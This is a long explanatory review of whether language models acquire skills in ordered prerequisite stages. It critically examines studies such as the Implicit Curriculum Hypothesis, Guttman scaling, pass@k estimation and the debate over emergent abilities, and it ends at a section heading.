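# Whether Language-Model Capabilities Develop in Ordered Prerequisite Stages, and What Elicitation Can Reveal of Them

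## What does it mean to say that capabilities come in ordered stages?

A large language model is a neural network that, given a stretch of text, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Some researchers hold that these models acquire skills in a fixed order, with each skill building on earlier ones, and that the right prompt or a little extra training can bring out a skill before the model shows it reliably. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, call one version of this the Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis, and suggest that developers could use a known order to check whether a training run is ahead of or behind schedule. Linguists have argued for half a century over the similar idea that people learning a second language pass through much the same sequence regardless of their native language or how they are taught.

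Developers don't set out the order in which a language model learns its skills. In pretraining, the first phase of training, they start with random parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and feed in text from the web, books and code. At each position the network assigns probabilities to the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this over hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens produces a network that can form plurals, name capital cities and add numbers, although none of these skills is written into the procedure. Developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training, and researchers can give each one the same tests to see roughly when a skill appeared. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) compares the move from studying finished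 models to studying checkpoints with the move from anatomy to embryology.

A model's behaviour can change a good deal after pretraining. A user can put a few solved examples into the prompt (in-context examples), which often raises the score on the next problem without changing the model's parameters. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by continuing the training on a smaller set of texts, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own answers, a grader or an automatic checker scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more probable. A jump in score after any of these procedures does not by itself show whether the procedure added a skill or brought out one the model already had, and much of the disagreement over the staged view is about which of these happened.

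### An ability and its display

Linguists met the same difficulty in people, and in 1965 Noam Chomsky separated competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does with it on a given occasion. Performance can overstate or understate competence. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who passes by cheating, without the knowledge, and another who has the knowledge but fails out of anxiety. The paper argues that researchers who study language models guard almost exclusively against the first kind of error and seldom ask whether a bad score understates what a model can do. *Representation in large language models* (2025) adds, following Harding and Sharadin, that evaluations often treat the score as if it were the ability.

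Anxiety has no obvious counterpart in a neural network, but other obstacles can also keep a model's performance below its competence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format, context length, limits on the form of the answer, and tokenization (how text is split into tokens). One of its examples is a false-belief test, which checks whether the test-taker understands that someone else is mistaken. A pretrained model may be unable to reply in the required format and still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the alternative endings. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes that, if the distinction between competence and performance applies to models at all, competence is the information in the probabilities a model assigns to strings of words, and performance is what it does when prompted.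 A tester can compare the probabilities of "the keys are on the table" and "the keys is on the table", or ask the model which sentence is grammatical, and the two methods may give different results.

*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compared pretrained models with their chat versions and found that instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests and suitable replies) improved performance but hardly changed competence, as measured from the networks' internal states. It is unclear, however, how far to trust internal measures. Researchers commonly use a probe, a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity, and Kendiukhov notes that a probe can succeed by using information the model never uses, or by learning the task itself.

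According to *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, the linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for language models. He holds that a model's behavior directly shows its competence, and that its failures are failures of competence. His objection applies to claims about hidden knowledge, but not to a simpler distinction that takes no position on inner knowledge. This distinction is between a capability, which is whatever a model can do under some feasible prompt, sampling budget or light training, and what the model does by default. Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out an ability the model already has. An ability is latent when the model has it but does not reliably show it under default prompting.

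### Five claims in one

"Capabilities come in ordered stages" packs at least five claims together, and evidence for one of them easily passes for evidence for the others.

The mildest version of the claim is that skills appear in a consistent order. Models of different sizes, trained on different texts, would then pass the same tests in much the same sequence. For instance, they would be able to copy a word before they could translate it. It would count against this claim if the order of skills correlated no better than chance from one family of models to the next, or if it changed whenever the tester moved the pass mark.

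Saying that earlier skills are prerequisites of later ones is much stronger than saying that they appear first. A prerequisite is a skill without which a model cannot learn or perform another, so the claim is causal. It is false for a given pair of skills if a model reliably does the later task but fails a fair test of the earlier one, or if the later skill appears on time in a training run where the developer withheld the material for the earlier one. Skill-it, a 2023 framework that Liu and colleagues describe, uses a weaker notion. It draws an arrow from one skill to another when training on the first reduces the data needed to learn the second. A skill can help in this way without being necessary.

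Ordered change can also be gradual. Every growing child passes 100 centimetres before 110, but these heights are not stages. A stage requires a qualitative change, which in a training record would look like a long flat stretch, a quick shift, and then a new level. A steady climb across closely spaced checkpoints would be evidence against abrupt stages, especially if the score gives partial credit. Kendiukhov describes a dispute over whether the sudden jumps in published results come from changes in the models or from all-or-nothing scoring.

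The claim that no learner can skip a stage covers every possible course of training, however unusual. A single curriculum that took a model to the third stage without the second would therefore refute it. The best-known form of the claim concerns people. Manfred Pienemann's Processability Theory holds that learners acquire only what their language processor can handle, in a fixed hierarchy. *Developing, Modelling and Assessing Second Languages* (Keßler, Lenzing and Liebner) presents it as a prominent theory in its field. Hudson's *Nothing Does Not Equal Zero* (1993) attacked the early research on such sequences for faulty analysis.

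The final claim, that elicitation can reveal a skill before a model shows it reliably, concerns measurement as much as development. It fails if the best prompts, repeated sampling and light fine-tuning elicit no better performance from an early checkpoint than from a network that certainly lacks the skill, such as one with random parameters. It also fails if the checkpoints that respond to elicitation are no more likely than the others to show the skill later in training.

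Some of these claims constrain each other. If a model must be able to pluralise a word before it can pluralise and then capitalise one, no model will learn the combination first and no curriculum can leave out plurals. A strict prerequisite therefore implies both an order and a no-skipping rule for that pair of skills. Few other implications hold between the claims. In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues (2023), as Liu and colleagues describe it, a network learns discrete skills in whatever order best reduces its prediction error, and the theory typically treats those skills as independent. Skills would then appear in order and in abrupt steps, but none would be a prerequisite for another. Models could also have many latent abilities even if no two models learned anything in the same sequence.

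### The implicational scale

Second-language researchers use the implicational scale as a standard tool for finding an order. It is also called a Guttman scale, after Louis Guttman, who described it in 1944. In a perfect scale, everyone who has a later skill also has all the earlier ones, so you can tell which skills a learner has from how many they pass. The table below gives invented results for five models and four skills, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The columns run from the skill the most models pass to the skill the fewest pass.

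| Model | Copies a word | Gives its plural | Translates it | Does multi-step arithmetic | Skills passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Models A to D keep to the pattern. Model E passes two skills, so the scale predicts copying and plurals, but the model in fact passes copying and translation. That makes two errors, a 0 where the scale predicts a 1 and a 1 where it predicts a 0. The coefficient of reproducibility measures the fit:

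$$\text{reproducibility} = 1 - \frac{\text{errors}}{\text{cells}} = 1 - \frac{2}{20} = 0.90$$

By convention 0.90 is the minimum for a valid scale, so this table just passes.

The figure overstates how well the data fit the scale, though. Guessing the majority result in each column, without looking at the individual models, would already get 16 of the 20 cells right, or 0.80. A second statistic, the coefficient of scalability, measures how much of the possible improvement over that guess the scale achieves. Here it is (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.50, below the usual minimum of 0.60. *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, from California State University, Northridge (CSUN), has the same reproducibility, with 5 errors in 50 cells, but the majority guess there gets only 0.60, so scalability is 0.75.

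In *How Is Vocabulary Learnt?*, González-Fernández (2025) applied the method to 314 learners of English whose first language was Chinese or Spanish. She tested them on eight aspects of word knowledge, including recognising a word's meaning and recalling its derivatives, and counted an aspect as mastered at 80% correct. The pooled results had a reproducibility of 0.94 and a scalability of 0.67, and the order was the same in both groups. When she lowered the pass mark to 75% for the Chinese speakers alone, two neighbouring aspects swapped places in the order.

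### Why a perfect scale does not prove prerequisites

Suppose a model learns to pluralise English nouns after 10 billion training tokens and to name the currencies of countries after 50 billion. The skills are unrelated, and plurals come first only because they are far more common in the training text. Checkpoints at 5, 20, 40, 60 and 80 billion tokens then give the rows 00, 10, 10, 11 and 11, a perfect scale with a reproducibility of 1.00. Suppose instead that the second skill is a composite task, pluralising a noun and then putting it in capitals, which the model learns at 50 billion tokens because it needed the plurals first. The rows are again 00, 10, 10, 11 and 11. No statistic computed from these rows can distinguish the two cases, because the rows are identical.

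The developer could separate them by repeating the training run with plurals removed from the text. The model would still learn the currencies at about 50 billion tokens, but it would learn the capitalised plurals late or never.

Testing more models does not solve this problem if the models share whatever causes the order. Developers take training text from much the same web, so a word form that is common in one collection is common in the next. A single growing quantity also produces a fixed order without prerequisites. As children grow taller, they can reach a lower shelf before a higher one, but reaching the lower shelf does not help them reach the higher one. *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data* (Linacre, 2000) simulated test results of this kind, using a model in which the chance of passing an item depends only on the person's ability and the item's difficulty, not on whether the person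 passed other items. Linacre found that the coefficient of reproducibility depended on how widely the people's abilities and the items' difficulties were spread, and that the 0.90 benchmark in effect requires a widely spread sample. He concluded that such coefficients are of little use for checking data quality.

Tasks can have high reproducibility even if they don't share an underlying ability. Suppose 90% of models pass an easy task, 10% pass a hard one, and the two results are independent. Only 1% of the models (0.1 × 0.1) will fail the easy task and pass the hard one, so the reproducibility is 0.99. *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling* (Kenny and Rubin, 1977) presents two ways to estimate how much of a coefficient is due to chance, one of them for independent items like these.

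A difficulty scale does not establish that one skill is a prerequisite for another, though the two ideas are easily confused. González-Fernández warns in a footnote that predicted difficulty is not the same as actual development, but then calls knowledge of the link between a word's form and its meaning a prerequisite for the other components. She may well be right, since it is hard to see how a learner could sort out several meanings of a word without having attached any meaning to it, but that argument rests on the nature of the skills and gets no support from the scale. Testing checkpoints improves on her design in one respect, because it follows a single learner through time, whereas she tested many learners once. Composite tasks also help, because the tester knows what went into them, though Liu and colleagues stress that the dependency they build into their tasks need not exist inside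 the model.

### Putting a number on "not reliably"

Language models usually pick each token at random according to the probabilities they compute, so the same prompt can yield a right answer on one try and a wrong answer on the next. Let *p* be the probability that a single sample solves a given problem. All of *k* independent samples fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and so the probability that at least one succeeds is

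$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If *p* = 0.02, one sample succeeds 2% of the time. Ten samples contain at least one success about 18% of the time, 35 samples about half the time, and 128 samples about 92% of the time. With the same model and prompt, a tester who draws one answer will almost always record a failure, while a tester who draws 128 will usually find a success.

If *p* is above zero, pass@k approaches 1 as *k* grows, so a high pass@k is weak evidence of capability when a lucky guess can be correct. On a multiple-choice question with four options, guessing gives *p* = 0.25, and at least one of 16 guesses is right 99% of the time. Pass@k is much more informative for computer programs, where it is usually used, because a random string has almost no chance of passing the tests.

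*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) treats the score on a set of problems as the mean of their pass@k values. An average pass@1 of 2% can come from a model that solves every problem 2% of the time, which gives a pass@128 of about 92%, or from a model that always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the rest, which leaves pass@128 at 2%. Repeated sampling can reveal latent capability only when the successes are spread thinly across problems.

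Testers have to estimate *p* from samples, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that putting the observed success rate straight into the formula gives a result that is consistently too low. The formula curves downwards as *p* rises, so a chance underestimate of *p* costs more than an equal overestimate gains. The paper's remedy is to draw *n* samples, with *n* at least as large as *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

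$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all *k*-sized subsets that contain at least one correct answer. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, a single batch of 200 samples then serves for pass@1, pass@10 and pass@100 alike. The estimate assumes independent draws from the model, a condition that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) calls critical. If the software always picks the most probable token, 128 samples are one answer copied 128 times.

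A model can fail many times in a row on a task it sometimes gets right. If its chance of success on each sample is *p* = 0.02, a batch of 50 samples contains no correct answer 36% of the time, and a tester needs 149 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

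## Do different language models acquire skills in the same order?

Early evidence for a shared order came from grammar. In *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021) trained networks of different designs to predict the next word. During training, they tested the networks on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. Scores followed highly correlated paths across designs. The networks' predictions at first resembled those of a model that ignores the order of recent words, then moved closer to those of a model based on short word sequences. Over time, the networks became more sensitive to sentence structure.

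Liu and colleagues tested a much wider range of skills, from copying a string of letters to solving word problems. Their Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis consists of three predictions. The first, compositional ordering, is that a task emerges no later than any task the researchers built from it. The second, cross-model stability, is that the order in which tasks emerge correlates between models more strongly than expected by chance. The third, representational alignment, is that tasks with similar activity inside the network have similar learning curves.

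### How the Implicit Curriculum study worked

Liu and colleagues needed models whose developers had released checkpoints, so they chose OLMo-2 (1, 7 and 13 billion parameters), OLMo-3 (7 billion), two 7-billion-parameter models from the LLM360 project, and several sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion. The two LLM360 models, Amber and Crystal, are useful to compare because Amber was trained mostly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture heavy in computer code. The paper's text refers to nine models, but the main results cover ten, including a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, which gives 45 pairs.

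The researchers took about 20 checkpoints from each model, all within the first trillion training tokens. They reported a spacing of roughly 20 billion tokens, but 20 evenly spaced checkpoints would be 15 billion tokens apart in Pythia's 300-billion-token runs and 50 billion apart in a trillion-token run. Skills that appear between the same two checkpoints get the same emergence time, so the study cannot order them.

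The study used 53 simple tasks and 38 composite tasks. The simple tasks included changing case, forming plurals, translating single words, naming capitals and currencies, arithmetic, logic, reading comprehension, and exercises from a 1976 kit of psychological tests. An answer was correct only if it matched the expected one exactly. The main analysis counted a task as having emerged at the first checkpoint where the model scored above 80% on it.

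The three basic logic tasks had only 12 true-or-false questions each, and one reading task had only five. A model that guesses at random gets more than half of 12 such questions right 39% of the time, and more than 80% right about 2% of the time. A single checkpoint that passed by chance could therefore make a task's measured emergence time too early, particularly in the comparisons that used a 50% pass mark.

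### A composite task and its parents

In the composite task *gerund_upper*, the model receives a verb such as "run" and has to answer "RUNNING". Its two parent tasks are forming the gerund ("run" to "running") and capitalizing a letter ("b" to "B"). Suppose a model passes the capitals test at 20 billion tokens and the gerund test at 60 billion. Under compositional ordering, it should pass *gerund_upper* at 60 billion tokens or later. Liu and colleagues would call a pass at 40 billion, after the capitals test but before the gerund test, a weak inversion, and a pass before both parents a strong inversion.

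The composite emerged no earlier than its parents in 54 of 76 cases, with 19 weak inversions and 3 strong ones. (Liu and colleagues don't explain how they get 76 cases from 38 composites.) Their formal hypothesis covers every composite and every parent, so the 22 exceptions refute it as written. The results still clearly tend in the predicted direction. If a composite and two parents emerged in random order, with no ties, the composite would come last in a third of cases and first in another third. Here it came last, or tied for last, in 71% and first in 4%.

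The 71% probably overstates the tendency, because a tie counts as a success. A composite that the model never learns may also count as a success. For the cross-model comparison, Liu and colleagues set the emergence time of unlearned tasks just after the end of training. If they used the same rule here, an unlearned composite could not break the predicted order. This could affect many cases, because 12 of the 38 composites end with spelling a word backwards and, according to a footnote in the paper, scores on the reversal composites usually stayed at zero throughout training.

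All three strong inversions involve giving a first letter. In the paper's example of the simple task, the input is a whole phrase, "the cat went up the tree", and the answer is "t". In the composite tasks, the model must give the first letter of a single word, such as the French translation of "hello". The simple task may just have been more confusing, in which case these inversions would be weak evidence about composition. The capitals test has a similar mismatch, since it uses single letters and *gerund_upper* uses whole words.

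Liu and colleagues built the dependencies into the tasks, so even if every composite emerged after its parents, that would not show that the model uses the parent skills. "RUNNING" appears in web text, and a model could learn to produce it directly from "run" without first forming "running". They cite Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), who found both step-by-step and direct processing in models on compositional tasks. A composite is also almost certainly harder than its parents. If a model gets 88% of gerunds and 90% of capitals right, and the errors are independent, it will get both right only 79% of the time (0.88 × 0.90). With an 80% threshold, it would pass both parent tasks and fail the composite, even if it learned all three at the same time.

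### The order the models followed

Copying emerged first, followed by simple string operations, extracting facts from a passage, and working out what a pronoun refers to. Logic and simple world knowledge came next, and then multistep arithmetic and more complex reasoning. Among the word tasks, changing case came before forming plurals and gerunds, which came before translation.

To compare two models, Liu and colleagues ranked the tasks by emergence time in each and computed Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

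$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where *n* is the number of tasks and *d*ᵢ is the difference between task *i*'s ranks in the two models. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and reversed orders give −1. The 45 pairs had a mean of .81 and ranged from .64 to .93. As a rough guide, for bell-shaped data without ties, a correlation of .81 means that two models put a randomly chosen pair of tasks in the same order about 81% of the time, where unrelated models would do so 50% of the time.

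Amber and Crystal correlated at .87 despite their very different training texts, which is good evidence that the order does not depend on a particular data mixture. Size seems to matter at least as much as family. OLMo-2 1B correlated at .92 with Pythia 1.4B, a model from another developer, but only at .72 with OLMo-2 13B. The lowest correlation, .64, was between the smallest and largest models in the study, Pythia 410M and OLMo-2 13B.

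All 45 correlations were statistically significant, but the tests treat the tasks as independent, and many of them overlap. For example, 22 of the 38 composites involve translation. Tasks that no model learned also raise the agreement because they tie for last in every ranking, but they give no evidence about the order of learning. The results cover models of up to 13 billion parameters, so they don't show whether larger models follow the same order or whether skills that appear only at larger sizes also have a common order.

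### What happens when the pass mark changes

How closely models agree on the order depends heavily on how emergence is defined. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine models (36 pairs) using four definitions. Two definitions set the same absolute threshold for every model, and the other two set a relative threshold, a fraction of the model's own best score on the task.

| A task emerges when the model | Mean correlation | Lowest pair | Highest pair |
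|---|---|---|---|
| scores above 50% | .860 | .597 | .955 |
| scores above 80% at three checkpoints in a row | .790 | .599 | .961 |
| reaches 50% of its own best score | .528 | .085 | .866 |
| reaches 80% of its own best score | .500 | .077 | .773 |

By the rough guide above, two models put about 84% of task pairs in the same order under the 50% absolute mark, but only 67% to 68% under the relative marks. For some pairs of models, the shared order disappears. The correlation between Pythia 1.4B and OLMo-2 13B was .716 when both had to score above 50%. When each had to reach half its own best score, it was .085, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

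Liu and colleagues suggest that relative thresholds measure the wrong thing. A model that never gets more than 10% of translations right reaches half its best score at 5%, perhaps very early in training. Under the relative definition, translation has then emerged, even though the model can hardly translate. They add that a stronger model may never meet the same criterion, which is puzzling, since any model reaches half its best score by its best checkpoint at the latest. In their view, an absolute threshold marks the point at which the underlying computation starts to work, plausibly because the network has formed a circuit for the task. Models would then share the order in which computations become feasible.

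Their explanation fits some pairs of models better than others. Under the relative definition, agreement between Pythia 410M and 1.4B fell only slightly, from .910 to .866, which makes sense if the two models have similar best scores. But agreement between OLMo-2 7B and 13B, both far larger than those Pythia models, fell from .865 to .563. That drop is hard to explain by a weak model passing tasks it cannot do.

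A rival explanation is that a shared pass mark mostly ranks tasks by difficulty. Imagine a model that learns every task at exactly the same rate, but with a different final score *c* on each:

$$\text{score}(t) = c\left(1 - e^{-t/T}\right)$$

Here *t* is the number of training tokens and *T*, which is the same for every task, sets the speed of learning. The score on a task with a final score of *c* reaches 50% at *t* = −*T* ln(1 − 0.5/*c*). If *T* is 100 billion tokens, the model reaches 50% after 69 billion tokens on a task with a final score of 100%, after 98 billion on one with a final score of 80%, and after 179 billion on one with a final score of 60%. It never reaches 50% on a task that levels off at 45%. But it reaches half its final score on all four tasks after 69 billion tokens.

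Skills can emerge in the same order in two models simply because the same tasks are hard for both. If one model learned twice as fast as the other, their absolute emergence times would differ but their rankings would match perfectly, even though neither learned one skill before another in any interesting sense. Relative thresholds remove this effect, and much of the agreement between models disappears.

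Difficulty probably doesn't explain all of the agreement between models, because 34 of the 36 pairs still had a statistically significant correlation under the 50% relative threshold. Relative thresholds also have faults, such as the extra noise from tasks on which a model's best score is close to zero. The fairest comparison, which Liu and colleagues do not report, would use only tasks that both models eventually do almost perfectly. On those tasks, half the best score is close to 50% accuracy, so the two definitions nearly coincide. If the correlation stayed around .86, the drop would mostly come from tasks that some models never master.

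The high agreement under absolute thresholds also doesn't show that the order stays the same when the threshold changes. Liu and colleagues compared different models at the same threshold, but did not compare a model's order at 50% with its order at 80%. Two tasks could swap places between those thresholds in every model without lowering the average agreement at either threshold.

This ambiguity may matter little for monitoring a training run, since a developer can use a stable ranking by difficulty just as well to tell whether a model is behind schedule. It matters much more to anyone who wants to read the ranking as a sequence of developmental steps.

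### Predicting a learning curve from the network's activity

The test of representational alignment used *function vectors*, lists of numbers that summarise a model's internal activity during a task. To make one, Liu and colleagues gave the model prompts with solved examples, kept the prompts it answered correctly, and averaged its activity at the last token before the answer. They used the full activity of one layer for most models, but for OLMo-2 13B they used a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Earlier researchers had found that such a vector can make a model perform the task on a prompt that contains no examples.

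They then held out one composite at a time and predicted its learning curve from the curves of the other tasks. The prediction is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{a}_c(t) = \sum_j w_j\, a_j(t)$$

where *a*ⱼ(*t*) is the model's score on task *j* at point *t* in training. The weights *w*ⱼ depend only on how close the function vectors are to one another, and stay the same throughout the curve. So if the vector for "translate and capitalise" lies near the vector for "translate", the shape of the translation curve will strongly influence the prediction.

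The predictions had an average R² of about .68 to .84 across 26 composites, depending on the model. The other 12 of the 38 composites all end in reversal. Liu and colleagues dropped tasks whose scores hardly varied. For OLMo-2 7B, the prediction for translating a French word into English and capitalising it had an R² of .99 and an average error of 1.7 percentage points. For the opposite direction, from English into French, the R² was only .51.

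The R² in this study is a squared correlation, which depends on the shape of the predicted curve, not its height. If the real scores are 40%, 60% and 80% and the predictions are 10%, 20% and 30%, R² is 1 even though the average error is 40 percentage points. Most accuracy curves rise during training, so the curves of two unrelated tasks can also correlate well. The plain average of all the other curves, without function vectors, would be a useful baseline, but Liu and colleagues don't report it.

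When Liu and colleagues used only the simple tasks to make the predictions, the error rose in all nine models, from an average of about 11 percentage points to 24. They call this a composition bottleneck, meaning that composite tasks share something that their components lack. A more mundane possibility is that composite tasks have lower scores than simple ones, so predictions made from simple tasks come out too high. The R² values are consistent with this, as they fell only from about .75 to .69 on average and rose slightly in two models.

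The method also cannot predict a skill before the model has it. Computing a function vector requires prompts that the model already answers correctly, and predicting a task's score at 300 billion tokens requires the other tasks' scores at 300 billion tokens. The result does suggest that a developer could test some composite tasks less often and estimate the missing scores from related tasks.

### A sequence that needs no pass mark

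*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examines word prediction rather than skills. It compares the probabilities that models give to ordinary words in ordinary sentences with estimates from much simpler methods. One such method is word frequency, which ignores the context. Another is an n-gram estimate, which is based on how often a word has followed the preceding *n* − 1 words. A bigram estimate uses one preceding word and a 5-gram estimate uses four. The paper also measures how similar a word's meaning is to the meanings of the words before it.

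They did this for 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The models covered two collections of training text and three designs: the transformer, which underlies most current language models, and two alternatives, Mamba and RWKV. In all of them, the match with plain word frequency peaked first, followed by the matches with longer and longer n-grams. Finding a curve's peak doesn't require choosing a pass mark, so this order avoids that problem with the Implicit Curriculum results.

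A regression of the models' predictions on word frequency, 5-grams and similarity of meaning showed three phases of training. First, the weights on word frequency and similarity of meaning rose sharply. Then the weight on word frequency fell while the weight on 5-grams rose. Finally, the weights began to settle. When the weight on word frequency peaked, the three measures together accounted for between 86% and 98% of the variance in the models' predictions. After the earliest steps of training, they always accounted for at least half.

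The phases varied more in timing than in order. Larger Pythia models generally reached them earlier than smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2 models the smaller one reached them first. When Michaelov and colleagues trained the three designs on the same text in the same order, the models' word probabilities correlated at .93 or higher from step 80 onwards. They suggest that predicting the next word may be the largest influence on the order of the phases, and possibly the decisive one. However, the Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

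These phases describe broad habits of prediction, and it is hard to infer an order of skills from them. Even if we know that a model relies on word frequency before 5-grams, we can't predict from this whether it will form plurals before it can translate. The larger Pythia models began to outscore the smaller ones on standard benchmarks only in the last phase, when the measured weights were already settling. If most recognisable skills also appear in that phase, we can learn little about their order from the n-gram sequence.

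### Training the same model again

Liu and colleagues tested one training run of each model, so they couldn't separate differences between models from the effects of the random seed, a number that determines a run's starting parameters and the order of its training texts. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured those effects by training Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new seeds for each size. Including the original runs, they had ten runs of each size.

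The runs were broadly very similar. Accuracy started to improve at around step 1,000, or roughly 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. Probes for grammatical and semantic information in the networks improved quickly between steps 1,000 and 10,000, then most levelled off. Step 10,000 is about 20 billion tokens into training, so the Implicit Curriculum study's widely spaced checkpoints would have largely missed this period.

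The models' individual answers varied much more. Van der Wal and colleagues compared runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sets of answers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa reached about 0.7 early in training and then settled at around 0.5. On four-option questions with evenly spread answers, 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to about 63% of the questions. The early peak may not reflect shared skill, since they suspect that all the runs began by choosing the same wrong answers. Two runs can therefore reach the same average score at the same time without solving the same problems.

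They also looked for a sequence in the parameters. They fitted a statistical model to summary statistics, such as the size and spread of the parameters, and it assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. In 48 of the 50 runs, the network moved through the states in a line and never returned to an earlier one. The exceptions were two runs of the 410-million-parameter model, which also had sudden jumps in training error and ended with unusually low accuracy. Both runs left the usual sequence long before their scores fell. These small models therefore usually follow a standard sequence, but changing the seed sometimes breaks it.

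*PolyPythias* does not rank tasks by emergence time, so we can't use it to estimate how well two runs of one model would correlate on Liu and colleagues' tasks. That correlation would set a natural ceiling for comparisons between different models. If it were only .85, an average of .81 between different models would be close to the best possible result, but if it were .98, the same average would reflect real differences in order. Also, on several of the harder benchmarks, every run of the larger models still performed at chance, so there was no order to compare.

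### Arithmetic and the school curriculum

*From Next-Token to Mathematics* (Mishra, Poesia and Goodman, 2024) reports that language models acquire mathematical skills during pretraining in an order that measurably correlates with the school curriculum, even though their training texts are usually in random order. The researchers generated new problems for 44 kindergarten to eighth-grade skills from the Common Core, a set of American school standards.

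An earlier version of the paper followed a single model, Pythia 12B, and shows how loosely a model's progress can match the school curriculum. After 28,000 training steps, the model did best on a kindergarten skill, adding and subtracting within 5. By 57,000 steps, it did best on that skill and two first-grade ones, all involving small sums. Around the middle of training, it also began to do well on simple powers, such as squares and cubes, which American children learn in sixth grade. By the end, it scored at least 30% on only seven of the 44 skills, so the comparison leaves out most of the curriculum. Even a close match would not show that models need the earlier lessons, because the curriculum also runs from easy to hard, and a model could match it just by learning easier skills first.

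The finished models in the same study provide some of the clearest evidence against a universal order. Google's Gemma 7B and Microsoft's phi-2 had almost the same overall accuracy, 62% and 63%. Gemma scored 94% on multiplying numbers with several digits, where phi-2 scored 22%. Gemma scored only 19% on comparing two fractions with different numerators and denominators, where phi-2 scored 90%. If a score of 50% counts as having learned a skill, Gemma had learned only the multiplication and phi-2 only the comparison of fractions. No single order of these two skills fits both models, unless one of them learned a skill and later lost it.

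If models acquired skills in the same order and differed only in how far they had progressed, the stronger model in any pair should do at least as well on every skill, apart from random error. Mishra and colleagues found this in only 23% of pairs. Some of the exceptions may be small differences that would disappear with more test questions, but a gap of more than 70 points in each direction is too large to explain this way.

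## Do skills arrive abruptly, or does the way they are measured make it seem so?

Steady improvement can produce a stable order of skills, so evidence for stages has to show a qualitative change. Researchers have looked for such changes by comparing finished models of different sizes and by comparing checkpoints from one training run. The best-known dispute was about model size, but a claim about development needs evidence from within training.

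### Emergent abilities and the reply

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose well above it. GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until the version with 13 billion parameters. They compared this pattern to a phase transition in physics and argued that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it.

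They also noted that the evidence might be misleading, because a test that demands an exact answer gives no credit for a nearly correct one and so can make gradual improvement look like a jump. On six of the emergent tasks, the probability that small models assigned to the right answers rose with model size, even while their scores stayed near chance.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, developed that suspicion into a general explanation. Suppose an answer is *L* tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with probability *p*^*L*, while the average number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*). For a ten-token answer:

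| Chance that each token is right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 3% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.70 removes two errors per answer but hardly moves the exact-match score, whereas going from 0.90 to 0.99 removes less than one error and adds 55 points. On a 100-question test, the model in the first row would most likely get no answers right, and a tester might conclude that it can't do the task. The formula also fits Wei and colleagues' list, in which GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters for three-digit sums but 175 billion for sums with four or five digits.

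Schaeffer and colleagues tested the explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same outputs by counting the edits needed to correct each answer, the jump became a smooth curve. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing measures. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those measures, since a measure used for most tasks will also appear in most findings. Their rescoring of LaMDA, another model family, is better evidence. Its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer.

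The reply shows how a smooth rise in *p* can look sudden, but it does not show that *p* rises smoothly on every task. It tested only four model sizes, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so it could easily have missed a jump. It also used finished models, which can't show how quickly *p* rose during training. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) offers a counterexample, a retrieval task that no transformer can solve with fewer than a certain number of layers, however performance is measured. But the reply addressed changes that are both sharp and unpredictable, and anyone who knows the minimum number of layers can predict when this ability becomes possible.

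### A threshold in the loss

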